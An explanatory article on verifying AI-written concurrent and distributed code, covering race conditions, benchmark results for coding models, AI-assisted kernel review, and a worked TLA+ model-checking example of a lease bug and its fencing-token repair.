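# Verifying AI-written concurrent and distributed code

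## Why do some bugs appear only in rare interleavings?

A concurrent program carries on several activities at the same time, and a distributed system does so across several networked computers. Nearly all web servers, databases and payment systems work this way, because one activity can continue while another waits for a disk or a network, and because several processors can divide the work. But such programs can have faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order, so a faulty program may still give the right answer on almost every run. That makes concurrent code hard to check, whoever wrote it, and coding agents (AI models that read a codebase, edit it and run tools with little supervision) now write it too. Ben Eggers of OpenAI said "Code got cheap, correctness did not" at BugBash 2026, a software-testing conference, according to notes on the blog emptysqua.re.

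### Threads and the lost update

A thread is a sequence of instructions that a processor carries out in order. One program can have many threads that share its memory, so any thread can read a value that another has written. The operating system's scheduler decides which thread runs at each moment. It may stop a thread after almost any instruction, run another, and return to the first later. An interleaving is one order in which the steps of several threads or machines take place. The programmer does not normally choose it, and it can change from one run to the next.

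*Concurrency* (2021), a textbook chapter by the computer scientists Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau, shows how errors can occur when two threads each add 1 to a shared counter. The programmer writes one line of code, but the processor carries it out in three steps: it reads the counter into the thread's private storage, adds 1 there, and writes the result back to memory. Suppose the counter is at 50 and the scheduler switches threads before the first thread writes its result back.

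| Order | Thread | Step | Thread's private copy | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thread 1 | reads the counter | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | Thread 1 | adds 1 | 51 | 50 |
| 3 | Thread 2 | reads the counter | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | Thread 2 | adds 1 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | Thread 2 | writes the result | 51 | 51 |
| 6 | Thread 1 | writes the result | 51 | 51 |

When both threads have finished, the counter is 51 instead of 52. Programmers call this a lost update. The line of code is correct for a single thread, so a reviewer who reads the program from top to bottom can easily miss the bug.

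Two threads of three steps have 20 possible interleavings, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts end at 52. The program still fails far less often than you would expect from that ratio, because the scheduler does not pick interleavings evenly. It usually lets a thread run for a long stretch, and the switch seldom falls inside the three steps. In *Concurrency*, each thread adds 1 ten million times. One run ended at the correct total of 20,000,000, and two others ended at 19,345,221 and 19,221,041, which is 3 to 4% short. The bad switch happens even less often than the lost updates do, since one switch can erase thousands of them. If Thread 2 completes ten thousand additions between Thread 1's read and its write, Thread 1's write erases all ten thousand. A program that updates its counter only occasionally could run for years before anyone noticed an error.

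### Naming the faults and the properties

The lost update is a race condition, a fault that depends on the order or timing of events. The usual fix is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. Each thread takes the lock before reading the counter and releases it after writing, so the other thread cannot read or write the counter in between.

Locks can introduce a different bug, deadlock, in which each of several threads waits for another, so none proceeds. For example, Thread 1 might hold lock A and wait for lock B while Thread 2 holds B and waits for A. Deadlock also occurs only in some interleavings. If Thread 1 takes both locks before Thread 2 tries to take either, the threads don't deadlock.

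To check a program for such faults, someone must first state what the program should do. A safety property is a statement that something bad never happens, such as two clients holding one lock. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer. The Surfing Complexity blog post *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) illustrates both with traffic lights. Crossing streets must never have green lights at the same time (safety), and a red light must eventually turn green (liveness).

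*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction between safety and liveness. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. An execution that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterward can repair the violation. With a liveness property, any finite part of an execution can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. A tester can therefore prove from a log that two clients held the same lock at the same time, but not that a request would never have been answered, because even after an hour's wait the answer might still have come.

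Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property because deadlock is a definite bad event. They also proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Engineers usually need both kinds because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out.

An invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state, meaning every state that some interleaving can produce. In the counter example, the counter should always equal its starting value plus the number of finished additions. The first five rows of the table satisfy this invariant, but the sixth violates it. Proofs of safety properties rely on invariants because a condition that holds at the start and is preserved by every possible step always holds, whatever the interleaving.

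### Counting the interleavings

For n threads of m steps each, the number of interleavings is

(nm)! / (m!)^n

where the exclamation mark stands for the product of all whole numbers up to the one before it. The nm steps could stand in (nm)! different orders if any order were possible. But each thread must carry out its own steps in sequence, so only one of the m! ways of shuffling that thread's steps can occur. Dividing by m! once for each thread removes the impossible orders.

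| Threads | Steps in each | Interleavings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 |
| 3 | 10 | about 5.55 trillion |
| 2 | 100 | about 10^59 |

A machine that tried a million interleavings a second would finish all 184,756 interleavings of two ten-step threads in about a fifth of a second, but would need about 64 days for three ten-step threads. The figure for two threads of 100 steps comes from *Variable and Thread Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Bindal, Bansal and Lal, 2012), which calls a program of that size "very small".

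The formula overstates the problem in some respects, as Computer Things' *What makes concurrency so hard?* (2024) explains. Different interleavings often pass through the same states, and steps that touch only a thread's private data don't affect the others. Three threads of four steps have 34,650 interleavings, but if only two steps in each thread touch anything shared, 90 remain. The formula can also give too low a count, because it counts only one outcome per step. A single step that might send one message, send a different message or crash triples the count. In the newsletter's rough example, a person who reasons correctly about 99.9% of the 20,000 states that matter in a system still misses 20.

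### Why repeated testing fails

An ordinary test fixes the input and checks the output but leaves the interleaving to chance, so repeating the test may exercise a different interleaving. If a fault occurs once in a million runs, the probability that at least one of 10,000 test runs will show it is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1%. In a service that handles 1,000 requests a second, the same fault occurs about every 17 minutes, or about 86 times a day.

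The team would need about three million test runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If 10,000 runs pass without a failure, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the fault occurs less often than about once in 3,300 runs. The same service could still fail every three or four seconds.

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* that Amazon's S3 storage service was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per request would happen about once a second. They attribute some of the bugs that survive testing to people's poor intuition for how often "extremely rare" combinations of events occur at that scale. One bug in the design of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, could have lost customers' data. It had got through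 extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing, and the shortest sequence of events that exposed it had 35 steps. Newcombe and colleagues do not excuse the bug as improbable, because AWS engineers had already observed many combinations of events at least as complicated.

The arithmetic above also overestimates the chance that testing will find a bug, because it assumes that test runs resemble real ones. A quiet test machine on a steady network may never produce the delay that a fault needs, and then even a billion runs would miss it. The age of bugs in existing code is consistent with this. According to the emptysqua.re notes, Jenny Qu of the firm Pebblebed analysed 125,000 bugs in the kernel, or central part, of an operating system and found that their average age was more than two years. Most of the long-lived ones were race conditions. Such bugs are not necessarily intricate, though.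 Most known concurrency bugs need only one or two forced switches between threads, so a tester who can control the switches may be able to find them.

### What distributed systems add

The computers in a distributed system, called nodes, generally share no memory and communicate only by sending messages. One node can crash while the rest keep running, which is called partial failure, whereas a fault in a single computer usually stops the whole machine. Kleppmann (2021) explains in *Distributed Systems*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, that the remaining nodes cannot know for certain that a node has crashed. When a node gets no reply, it cannot tell whether the other node has crashed or is just slow, or whether a message was lost or delayed. If an online shop asks a payment service to charge a card and gets no reply, repeating the request may charge the customer twice, but giving up may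 leave the customer charged for goods the shop never sends.

Engineers therefore set a timeout, after which one node treats another as dead. Sometimes the other node is still alive. Programs in some languages must occasionally pause to reclaim unused memory, and Kleppmann cites pauses of several minutes, as well as network delays of more than a minute inside a single data centre. A program that resumes after such a pause normally doesn't detect that time has passed, so it keeps acting on information that may be long out of date.

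Messages can also overtake each other. Suppose one message creates a record and the next updates it. A node that receives them in reverse order tries to update a record that does not exist, then creates the record without the update. Timestamps do not reliably restore the order, because clocks disagree. Most computer clocks are accurate to about 50 parts per million, or roughly four seconds a day. Regular correction over the network reduces the difference to a few milliseconds in good conditions, but a reply can still have an earlier timestamp than the message it answers.

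An outage at AWS in October 2025 involved several of these factors at once. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to a race condition in the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records. One component, the Planner, regularly writes plans that list the current addresses. Three independent copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied.

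On the night of 19 October, one Enactor made this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, relying on a check that was now out of date. The second Enactor, which had begun deleting outdated plans, deleted the old plan, and this removed all the addresses for DynamoDB in the region. The automatic system could not repair the damage, so operators had to step in. Customers had trouble reaching the database for almost three hours, and other services were still recovering the following afternoon. As in the lost update, a process read something, was delayed, and then wrote based on what it had read.

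After the addresses were restored, AWS had a different kind of problem. The software that manages its rental servers had so much work waiting that tasks timed out before they could finish, and engineers had to hold back new work and restart machines. This resembles what Brooker and Desai, in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, call a metastable failure, in which a system does not recover by itself after the original trigger is gone. In their view, such behaviour does not fit neatly under safety or liveness, so checking for those two kinds of property can miss it.

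### What each method examines

Engineers have four main methods for finding faults that depend on order. Model checking automatically searches a formal model, a mathematical description of a system's states and steps, for a state or sequence that breaks a property. It can expose a design mistake before anyone has written the code, but it does not check the code itself. Controlled testing runs the code under crashes, delays and interleavings that the tester selects. In trace validation, engineers record what the running code did and check whether the formal model allows it; Brooker and Desai describe an AWS tool, PObserve, that does this with logs from both tests and live services. A proof is a mathematical argument about every possible execution of a design or program. AWS has judged proofs worth the considerable effort for critical security boundaries, such as the one between a customer's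 virtual machine and its host computer.

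## How often is AI-written concurrent code wrong, and who notices?

Whether model checking, controlled testing, trace validation and proof are worth the effort for AI-written code depends on how often that code has concurrency faults and how many of them reviewers and ordinary tests already catch. The most detailed measurement comes from *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for concurrent Java programs.

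### The CONCUR benchmark

Huang and colleagues took 43 problems from a 2006 textbook on Java concurrency and had an AI model write variants of them. They checked the variants by hand and kept 72, for a total of 115 problems. One problem is to implement a number that several threads can safely update. Each of 23 AI models had to write a complete program for every problem, including the main method, where a Java program starts and which had to create the threads that use the rest of the code.

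A program passed if it compiled and if Java Pathfinder, a model checker for Java programs, reported no error. Java Pathfinder works through a program's possible interleavings one after another, by a search that the next section explains. To keep the search manageable, the problems specify small numbers of threads and loop repetitions. Huang and colleagues also limited the time for each search, to nine seconds in the configuration they print, and limited its depth to ten times what a correct reference solution had needed. These are the results for the four best models:

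| Model | Passed at first attempt | Passed within three attempts | Deadlocks | Data races | Uncaught exceptions | Checker stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89 (77%) | 105 (91%) | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 78 (68%) | 91 (79%) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76 (66%) | 85 (74%) | 6 | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 69 (60%) | 95 (83%) | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |

The four columns on the right describe first attempts. A data race occurs when two threads can access the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them writes, as in the lost update. An uncaught exception is an error that ends the program, and it may have nothing to do with threads. Only 8 of GPT-5's 115 programs (7%) had a deadlock or a data race, so its 23% failure rate overstates how often it made those two mistakes.

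The higher figure for three attempts matters only if you can tell which of the three programs is correct. The benchmark uses Java Pathfinder to check them. A developer without such a tool may have three programs that all seem to work, so the first-attempt figure is more relevant. Extra attempts also help less than they would if the results were independent. If GPT-5 had an independent 77% chance on every problem each time, it would solve about 99% of them within three attempts. It solved 91%, because it failed ten problems all three times.

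The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. Java Pathfinder sometimes stopped before it had finished, and Huang and colleagues counted those programs as failures, though they accept that some may have been correct. If all of them were, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 would tie at 93 problems solved. The error counts are also approximate, because the paper's totals for all 23 models are 68 deadlocks and 77 data races, but its rows for the individual models add up to 47 deadlocks and 71 data races. The errors listed for GPT-5 account for only 22 of its 26 failures.

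### Programs that passed but were wrong

Java Pathfinder had no specification of what each program should compute, so a program could pass and still be wrong. To measure how often this happened, Huang and colleagues read 115 of the 829 programs that had passed at the first attempt. They judged 106 (92%) to be correct. Of the other nine, four sent wrong values between threads, two ended threads improperly, two had threads that never interacted, and one had incomplete classes. If the same share of GPT-5's passing programs were correct, its success rate would fall from 77% to about 71%.

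In one of the wrong programs, two threads were supposed to share an object that records a server's status, but the program gave each thread its own copy. Threads that share nothing can't have a data race, so the checker reported nothing.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* that a program can also have a race condition without a data race. Suppose a program takes a lock to read a bank balance, releases it, and takes it again to write the new balance. The lock protects every access, but another thread can still change the balance between the read and the write. CONCUR's race detector looks for unprotected accesses, so it would not flag this. It can also flag races that do no harm, since Li and colleagues cite studies in which most data races turned out to be harmless.

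CONCUR's tasks are also easier than much real work. They fit in one file, use few threads and come from a well-known textbook that the models may have seen in training. None involves several computers, so the benchmark does not test for lost messages or partial failure. Each problem includes everything the model needs, whereas a coding agent in a large codebase has to find which existing code touches the same data.

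### Newer models

All four models in the table now have successors, and Huang and colleagues plan to add new models to a public leaderboard. Some figures for later models come from Sonar, a company that sells a tool for static analysis, which examines code without running it. Sonar gave each model thousands of Java tasks and counted the places where the code broke its rules. Carlsen-Phelan, in *GPT-5.5’s biggest blind spot*, lists the concurrency bugs per million lines:

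| Model | Concurrency bugs per million lines | Average lines per bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 High | 241 | 4,100 |
| GPT-5.2 High | 470 | 2,100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 170 | 5,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 129 | 7,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 133 | 7,500 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 69 | 14,500 |

The rate rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, then fell with GPT-5.5. It is only an indirect measure of skill. Most code involves no threads, so a model that uses threads more often will probably have more of these bugs per million lines even if it uses them equally well. The tool finds only the patterns it has rules for, and the table includes no code by human programmers for comparison.

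In one of Sonar's patterns, a thread holds a lock while it sleeps and repeatedly checks whether a condition has become true. If another thread needs the same lock to make the condition true, the two threads deadlock. A single-threaded test will not reveal the deadlock.

The evidence for distributed code is weaker. *Beyond Code*, a workshop report by Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026), states that AI-written code for distributed systems "frequently lacks the proper concurrency controls", but this is expert judgement, and the report gives no measured rate. Researchers have also had AI models write distributed key-value stores (simple databases), which a later section discusses.

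### What human reviewers catch

The Linux kernel has unusually good public records of bugs and reviews. When developers fix a kernel bug, they often name the earlier change that introduced it. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) used these references to calculate how long each type of bug had survived.

| Type of bug | Number | Average life | Median life |
|---|---|---|---|
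| All | 125,183 | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Race conditions | 1,188 | 5.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Deadlocks | 1,683 | 2.2 years | 0.8 years |

Race conditions lasted longest of the bug types Qu lists. Deadlocks lasted less than half as long, perhaps because a frozen program is easier to notice than a wrong value. These figures are rough because Qu sorted the bugs by keywords in developers' descriptions, and developers named the change that caused the bug in only about 28% of fixes. Qu identified only 1,188 races of any age, while nearly 17,000 bugs survived for five years or more, so the figures do not support the claim, from notes on Qu's conference talk, that most long-lived bugs were races.

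In 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock in the kernel's networking code by removing a step that released an object. In some circumstances the code then never freed the object's memory, and this bug survived for 19 years. Reproducing it took about 20 minutes of running one particular test in a loop.

Many changes get no visible review, so a bug can survive for years without any reviewer having read the code. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten years of emails about the kernel's memory management. In its samples, more than half of each year's proposed changes received no reply. Automatic tools supplied 7% of the feedback, and people supplied the rest. Yearly email traffic on the mailing list nearly tripled between 2015 and 2025. If AI increases the number of changes further, the share that an expert reads will probably fall unless AI also does some of the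 reviewing.

### What AI reviewers catch

Lin and colleagues built such a reviewer, called FLINT. It uses an AI model to extract rules from past discussions between developers. When a new change arrives, it gives the model the relevant rules and source code. In one test it found a real race in code that compresses memory. Each processor had its own working area and lock, and a task looked up the area for its current processor before taking the lock. If the scheduler moved the task to another processor in between, the task used the wrong processor's area and could corrupt data.

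Developers had already fixed that race, so the test shows that FLINT can recognise a known kind of mistake. The two new problems it found in the kernel version then under development were a misused variable and an inconsistent name, not races. On concurrency bugs, FLINT's reports matched the eventual fixes up to 21% better than reports from the AI model alone, as scored by another AI model. The validation set had only 21 bugs, and 35% of FLINT's reports were false positives.

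A larger system, Sashiko, reviews every change sent to the main kernel mailing list. Gushchin (2026) announced it in March 2026 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Gushchin reported that it found 53% of 1,000 recent kernel bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed, according to the text quoted in *The Sashiko patch-review system*. Because the test included only bugs that humans had missed, it can't show whether AI or human reviewers find more, but it does show that AI review can add a lot to human review. The test covers all types of bug and gives no separate figure for races.

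Sashiko also reports bugs in the code surrounding a change. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) puts the chance at about one in five that a meaningful part of a review describes a bug that was there before the change, such as a race. That could help with concurrency, where a new line may be wrong only because of what an old one does. But somebody has to decide whether each report is true. Sashiko's documentation puts false positives within 20%, based on limited manual checks. In *Stop false review statements* (2026), Kozlowski, a kernel maintainer, objects to the number of false positives and to "useless noise". Race reports are especially hard to check, because the maintainer has to work out whether the interleaving described can really happen.

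Qu trained a small AI model to flag risky changes. It flagged 92% of the changes from 2024 that had introduced bugs, and only 1.2% of the safe ones. Qu again gives no figure for races. The two sides of a race are often in different files, and Qu warns that the model can miss bugs that span several files.

A more detailed trial involved a single bug. Category Labs develops software for Monad, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). To save time, the software runs several transactions at once and records the values each one reads. If an earlier transaction changes a value that a later one has already read, the software reruns the later one. Engineers relaxed this rule for account balances, because a transaction often requires only that the balance be large enough. In a separate branch of the code, a new check made sure that accounts kept enough money for fees. The check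 depended on the exact balance but did not record this, so the software could accept a result based on an old balance. Only one computer on a test network crashed, because the fault appears only in some interleavings.

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that engineers gave Claude Opus 4.8 this code and the design document in June 2026, and the model missed the bug in repeated trials. The engineers then supplied a formal specification of the function and asked the model to sketch a proof that the code met it. The model wrote a false proof. When they asked it in the same conversation to look for a counterexample, it found the bug.

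So the model needed more than a request for a proof. It had a specification that defined exactly what would count as an error, and it was now asked to look for one. Category Labs lists no trial for this bug that requested a counterexample without the specification, so we can't tell how much the specification and the request each contributed. Such failures also may not last. Claude Opus 4.6 missed a different Monad bug in ordinary review and found it only while attempting a proof, but Opus 4.8 found it in ordinary review three months later. Category Labs warns that the sample is small and that earlier discussions of that bug may have entered the newer model's training data.

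### Tests that share the code's assumptions

Coding agents usually write tests as well as code, and they base both on the same understanding of the task. Suppose an agent writes a function that reads a bank balance, checks that there is enough money and subtracts a withdrawal. If the agent assumes that nothing else can change the balance between the check and the subtraction, it will not add a lock or think to test two overlapping withdrawals. It will test one withdrawal that should succeed and one that the function should refuse. Both tests will pass, and together they will run every line of the function, but two simultaneous withdrawals of $80 from an account with $100 could both succeed.

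CONCUR provides some evidence of this, because the models wrote both the code and the main method that ran it. In 23 programs the main method ran everything in a single thread. Huang and colleagues read these programs and found that 19 were meant for use by several threads. One was a vehicle tracker that stored locations in a data structure that many threads can safely share, but its main method only created the tracker, entered two vehicles and stopped. Even Java Pathfinder would miss a race in such code, because it can only reorder the steps of threads that the program starts. Huang and colleagues caught these programs with a separate check on the number of threads. CONCUR's tasks did not include writing tests, so it can't show how often agents write tests with the same gap.

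People who test their own code have this problem too, which is one reason teams ask a colleague to review it. A second agent may be a poor substitute if it runs on the same AI model, since it may make the same assumption. Repeated trials with Claude Opus 4.8 did not expose the Monad bug. A check is more independent when its standard of correctness comes from somewhere else, such as a property a person wrote or a general rule that threads must not deadlock.

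### Failures in use

To attribute a failure to a race in AI-written code, you need to know that a race caused it and that an AI model wrote the faulty lines. One published case comes close. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes FuzzingBrain, a system that finds and repairs security flaws. Its developers generated more than 90% of its code with AI help. During an exhibition round of a competition, the service that submitted its results deadlocked after a few hours. Separately, several processes wrote to the same file, so the system sometimes submitted the wrong one. The developers fixed both faults but do not say whether AI wrote the lines responsible. They add that debugging was harder because they did not know the code well.

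AWS likewise identified a race in its account of the October 2025 outage but did not say who or what wrote the code. The number of failures caused by races in AI-written code is therefore unknown, and a short list of public cases would be weak evidence that such code is safe. Half of the races in Qu's study took more than 2.6 years to find. A race that a coding agent wrote at the start of 2025 is less than two years old, so it may not have been found yet.

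## How does model checking find a rare interleaving in a design?

A race can survive for years because reviewers and tests find the bad interleaving only by luck. A model checker checks every order of events that the design allows, however unlikely, within limits the engineer sets.

### A lease that expires too soon

Suppose several clients (programs on different computers) share a file on a storage server. To change the file, a client reads it, edits its copy and writes it back. If two clients do this at once, one could overwrite the other's update, so each must first get a lock from a lock service. But if a client crashes while it holds the lock, the lock never becomes free. Surfing Complexity's *Locks, leases, fencing tokens, FizzBee!* (2025) shows this with a small formal model in FizzBee, a specification language that resembles Python. FizzBee's checker lets a process crash after any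 step, and it reported a deadlock in which the first process had taken the lock and crashed.

Lock services therefore often grant leases, which are locks that expire after a set time. Kleppmann (2016) describes how a lease can fail. Client A takes the lease and pauses for so long that the lease expires. Client B takes the lease and writes to the file. Client A then resumes as if it still held the lease and overwrites B's work. The HBase database once had this bug. The data store etcd, which also offers locks, comes with two small programs that reproduce it.

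### Describing the design in TLA+

TLA+ is a specification language developed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. It describes a system with set theory and logic instead of instructions for a processor. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, give the typical form of a specification as

Init ∧ □Next ∧ Liveness

Init describes the possible starting states and Next describes the possible steps. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the box means "always". Liveness contains assumptions about what must eventually happen, which safety checks can ignore.

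A state gives a value to every variable. The lease design needs five:

| Variable | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| holder | the client that the lock service treats as holding the lease | none |
| grants | how many leases the service has granted | 0 |
| stage | whether each client is waiting, working or finished | both waiting |
| number | the number of the lease each client received | 0 for both |
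| log | the lease numbers of the writes the server has accepted, in order | empty |

Next is a list of actions, which are the kinds of step the system can take. This design has three: a client takes the lease, the lease expires, or a client writes. In TLA+ the first looks like this, with c standing for either client:

```
Take(c) ==
  /\ stage[c] = "waiting"
  /\ holder = "none"
  /\ holder' = c
  /\ grants' = grants + 1
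  /\ number' = [number EXCEPT ![c] = grants + 1]
  /\ stage'  = [stage EXCEPT ![c] = "working"]
  /\ UNCHANGED log
```

A variable with a prime mark (') refers to its value after the step, and one without refers to its value before the step. The first two lines therefore require that the client is waiting and that nobody holds the lease, and the other lines describe the result. The expiry action sets holder back to none. The write action adds the client's lease number to the log and marks the client as finished.

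The formal model has no clock. A lease can expire at any moment after the service grants it. A paused client is one that takes no step while others do, so the model covers pauses of every length. To keep the example small, each client takes the lease once and writes once.

The invariant is that the numbers in the log always increase. If the log contains 2 followed by 1, a client with an old lease has overwritten the work of a client with a newer one.

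### Searching the states

TLC is the standard model checker for TLA+. Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, explain that it keeps a set of all the states it has seen and a queue of those it has not yet expanded. Both begin with the starting states. TLC then repeats these steps:

1. Take the state at the front of the queue and work out every state that one action can produce from it. If there are none, report a deadlock.
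2. Discard any state already in the seen set.
3. Test the invariant on each new state. If one breaks it, stop and report how the system got there.
4. Add each remaining new state to the seen set and to the back of the queue, and record which state it came from.

TLC uses breadth-first search. It puts new states at the back of the queue, so it examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. The first violation it finds is therefore one of those reachable in the fewest steps, although Yu and colleagues guarantee this only when TLC runs on a single thread.

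In the lease design, either client can take the first lease, so there are two states after one step. If A took it, the lease can now expire or A can write. B has the same choices, so there are four states after two steps. At the third step, TLC finds its first duplicates. If A writes and then the lease expires, the result is the same state as if the lease expires and then A writes. TLC keeps one copy and explores its successors only once.

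| Steps from the start | States produced | New states | New states that break the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

The last row shows every state five steps away, although TLC stops at the first violation. The two bad states are mirror images, with A and B exchanged. One has this counterexample:

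| Step | Action | Holder | A | B | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | waiting | waiting | empty |
| 1 | A takes lease 1 | A | working | waiting | empty |
| 2 | the lease expires | none | working | waiting | empty |
| 3 | B takes lease 2 | B | working | working | empty |
| 4 | B writes | B | working | finished | 2 |
| 5 | A writes | B | finished | finished | 2, 1 |

To save memory, the model checker TLC keeps only a 64-bit fingerprint of each state in its set of seen states. The fingerprint is a number calculated from the state's contents. To print a counterexample, TLC follows its records back to the start and then recalculates the states along the path. An engineer can read these states in order and see which step should have been impossible.

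This small design allows 20 complete runs, and six of them break the invariant. In a real system, the proportion of runs that break it would be tiny, because clients rarely pause for longer than a lease lasts. That rarity makes the bug hard to find by testing but does not affect the model checker's search.

Java Pathfinder, the checker used for the CONCUR results, applies the same idea to a program's own states. By default, it searches depth-first. It follows one interleaving as far as it can, returns to the last point where another thread could have run, and tries that thread instead. The first failing interleaving it finds may therefore be much longer than necessary.

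### Repairing the design

A client that checks its lease just before writing can still be unsafe because, as Kleppmann points out, the pause can fall between the check and the write. If the formal model includes the check as a separate action, there is still a counterexample, but the shortest one grows from five steps to seven.

Kleppmann's fix uses a fencing token, a number that rises each time the service grants a lease. The client sends its number with every write. The storage server records the highest number it has processed and rejects any write with a lower one. The formal model already numbers the leases, so only the write action has to change. It now adds a number to the log only if that number is higher than every number already there, and the client finishes whether or not its number is added.

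When TLC runs again, A's late write leaves the log unchanged, with 2 as its only entry. The search continues until the queue is empty. It has then examined all 29 reachable states and found no violation. (TLC would report the states in which both clients have finished as deadlocks, since nothing more can happen, so the engineer turns that check off.)

In this case it is also easy to see why the repair works. The server accepts a number only if it is higher than all the earlier ones, so no step can put the log out of order. That argument holds for any number of clients, whereas the search covered only two.

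The result also depends on the choice of invariant. Surfing Complexity used a different one, which required that at most one process be in its critical section (the part of the program that needs exclusive access) at a time. FizzBee found a violation even with fencing tokens. Two clients can both act as if they hold the lease, and if the one with the lower token number reaches the storage first, the server accepts its request, so their work can overlap. Kleppmann agreed that tokens do not prevent this. The blogger had read Kleppmann's article years earlier but noticed the problem only when modelling it.

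The overlap can cause an update to be lost. If B takes lease 2 and reads the file before A's delayed write arrives with number 1, the server accepts A's write because it has not yet processed a higher number. B then writes back its edited copy, which lacks A's change. The log contains 1, 2, as the invariant requires, but A's update is gone. TLC would miss this because the formal model has no action for reading. Kleppmann advises using tokens on every access under the lock, which solves the problem because the server can reject A's write if B's read carries the number 2.

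### State explosion

Adding clients to the repaired lease design quickly increases the number of states:

| Clients | Reachable states | States if clients are interchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 15 |
| 3 | 241 | 43 |
| 4 | 2,777 | 125 |
| 5 | 41,021 | 369 |
| 6 | 734,485 | 1,099 |

This is called state explosion, and both extra clients and extra variables cause it. Thirty true-or-false variables have more than a billion combinations of values. If clients could return for new leases, the grant counter would rise forever and the search would never end.

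The simplest remedy is to set small bounds. In an example by Yu and colleagues, the specification allows any number of processors and queues of any length, but the engineer tells TLC to check three processors and at most three messages in each queue. The specification stays general, so the engineer can raise the limits later.

The last column of the table shows the effect of symmetry. A state in which A holds lease 1 and B is waiting differs only in the clients' names from one in which B holds lease 1 and A is waiting. If the engineer declares the clients interchangeable, TLC explores only one of the two. *An introduction to symmetry in TLA+* (Vanlightly, 2024) gives an example with two nodes and two counters, in which symmetry reduces 27 states to 11. If the clients aren't really interchangeable, for example because the design gives A priority over B, treating them alike could hide a bug.

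Partial-order reduction skips orders of events that make no difference. Suppose A has taken lease 1 and B has taken lease 2. It no longer matters whether B's lease expires before, between or after the two writes, so a checker can explore one of these orders instead of three. It can't do the same with the expiry of A's lease, because if it always let A write before that lease expired, B could never write first and the search would miss the bug. Before skipping an order, the checker must therefore establish that neither of the two steps affects the other or enables a third step that does. Yu and colleagues listed the technique as a possible addition to TLC.

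Engineers can also use coarser actions, each covering several steps of the real program. This leaves fewer points at which another client can intervene, but combining steps is safe only if nothing can intervene between them in the real program. Suppose an engineer describes the lease check and the write as one action. In that formal model, a client can write only while it holds the lease, so TLC finds no violation even without fencing tokens. The real system still has the bug, because a client can pause between the check and the write.

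More computing power helps too. TLC can move data to disk when memory is full and share the work among many machines. Lamport and colleagues reported that by 2002 its largest search had covered about 900 million states. *TLC Model Checker*, a summary from Markus Kuppe's master's thesis, mentions a later search that ran for several weeks. It also warns that TLC slows sharply once the seen set no longer fits in memory.

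### What a completed search establishes

A completed search of the repaired lease design shows that its invariant holds in every reachable state with two clients, each using the lease once. It does not cover three clients, and more clients or messages can expose new bugs. Before TLC existed, Lamport and colleagues spent about seven months on hand proofs for a protocol that kept data consistent between processors. They found a bug whose simplest scenario needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. They believe no model checker could have searched all the states of a system that large. For the next processor's protocol, the largest system TLC could feasibly check had three processors, one unit of shared memory and about 12 million states.

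Searches with small bounds are still useful because many bugs need only a few participants. The lease bug, for example, needs only two clients. When a full search is too large, TLC can follow random paths through a bigger system. This may find bugs that need more participants, but it does not show that none remain.

The result also covers only the events in the formal model. In the lease design, the storage server never crashes. If a real server restarted and lost its record of the highest number it had received, it would accept A's late write. TLC would find this error if an engineer added a crash action that erased the number, but it can't detect that the action is missing. The search also doesn't show that the code follows the design, which requires separate methods that a later section covers.

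Fingerprints add a small uncertainty. If two different states have the same fingerprint, TLC discards the second and may never reach the states beyond it. With 12 million states, the chance that any two share a fingerprint is about one in 250,000, and with 900 million it is about 2%. *The Beginner's Guide to TLA+* (clcanny, 2023) shows that TLC prints its own estimate of this risk after a successful run. TLC also prints the number of states left in the queue, which should be zero.

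### Why liveness is harder

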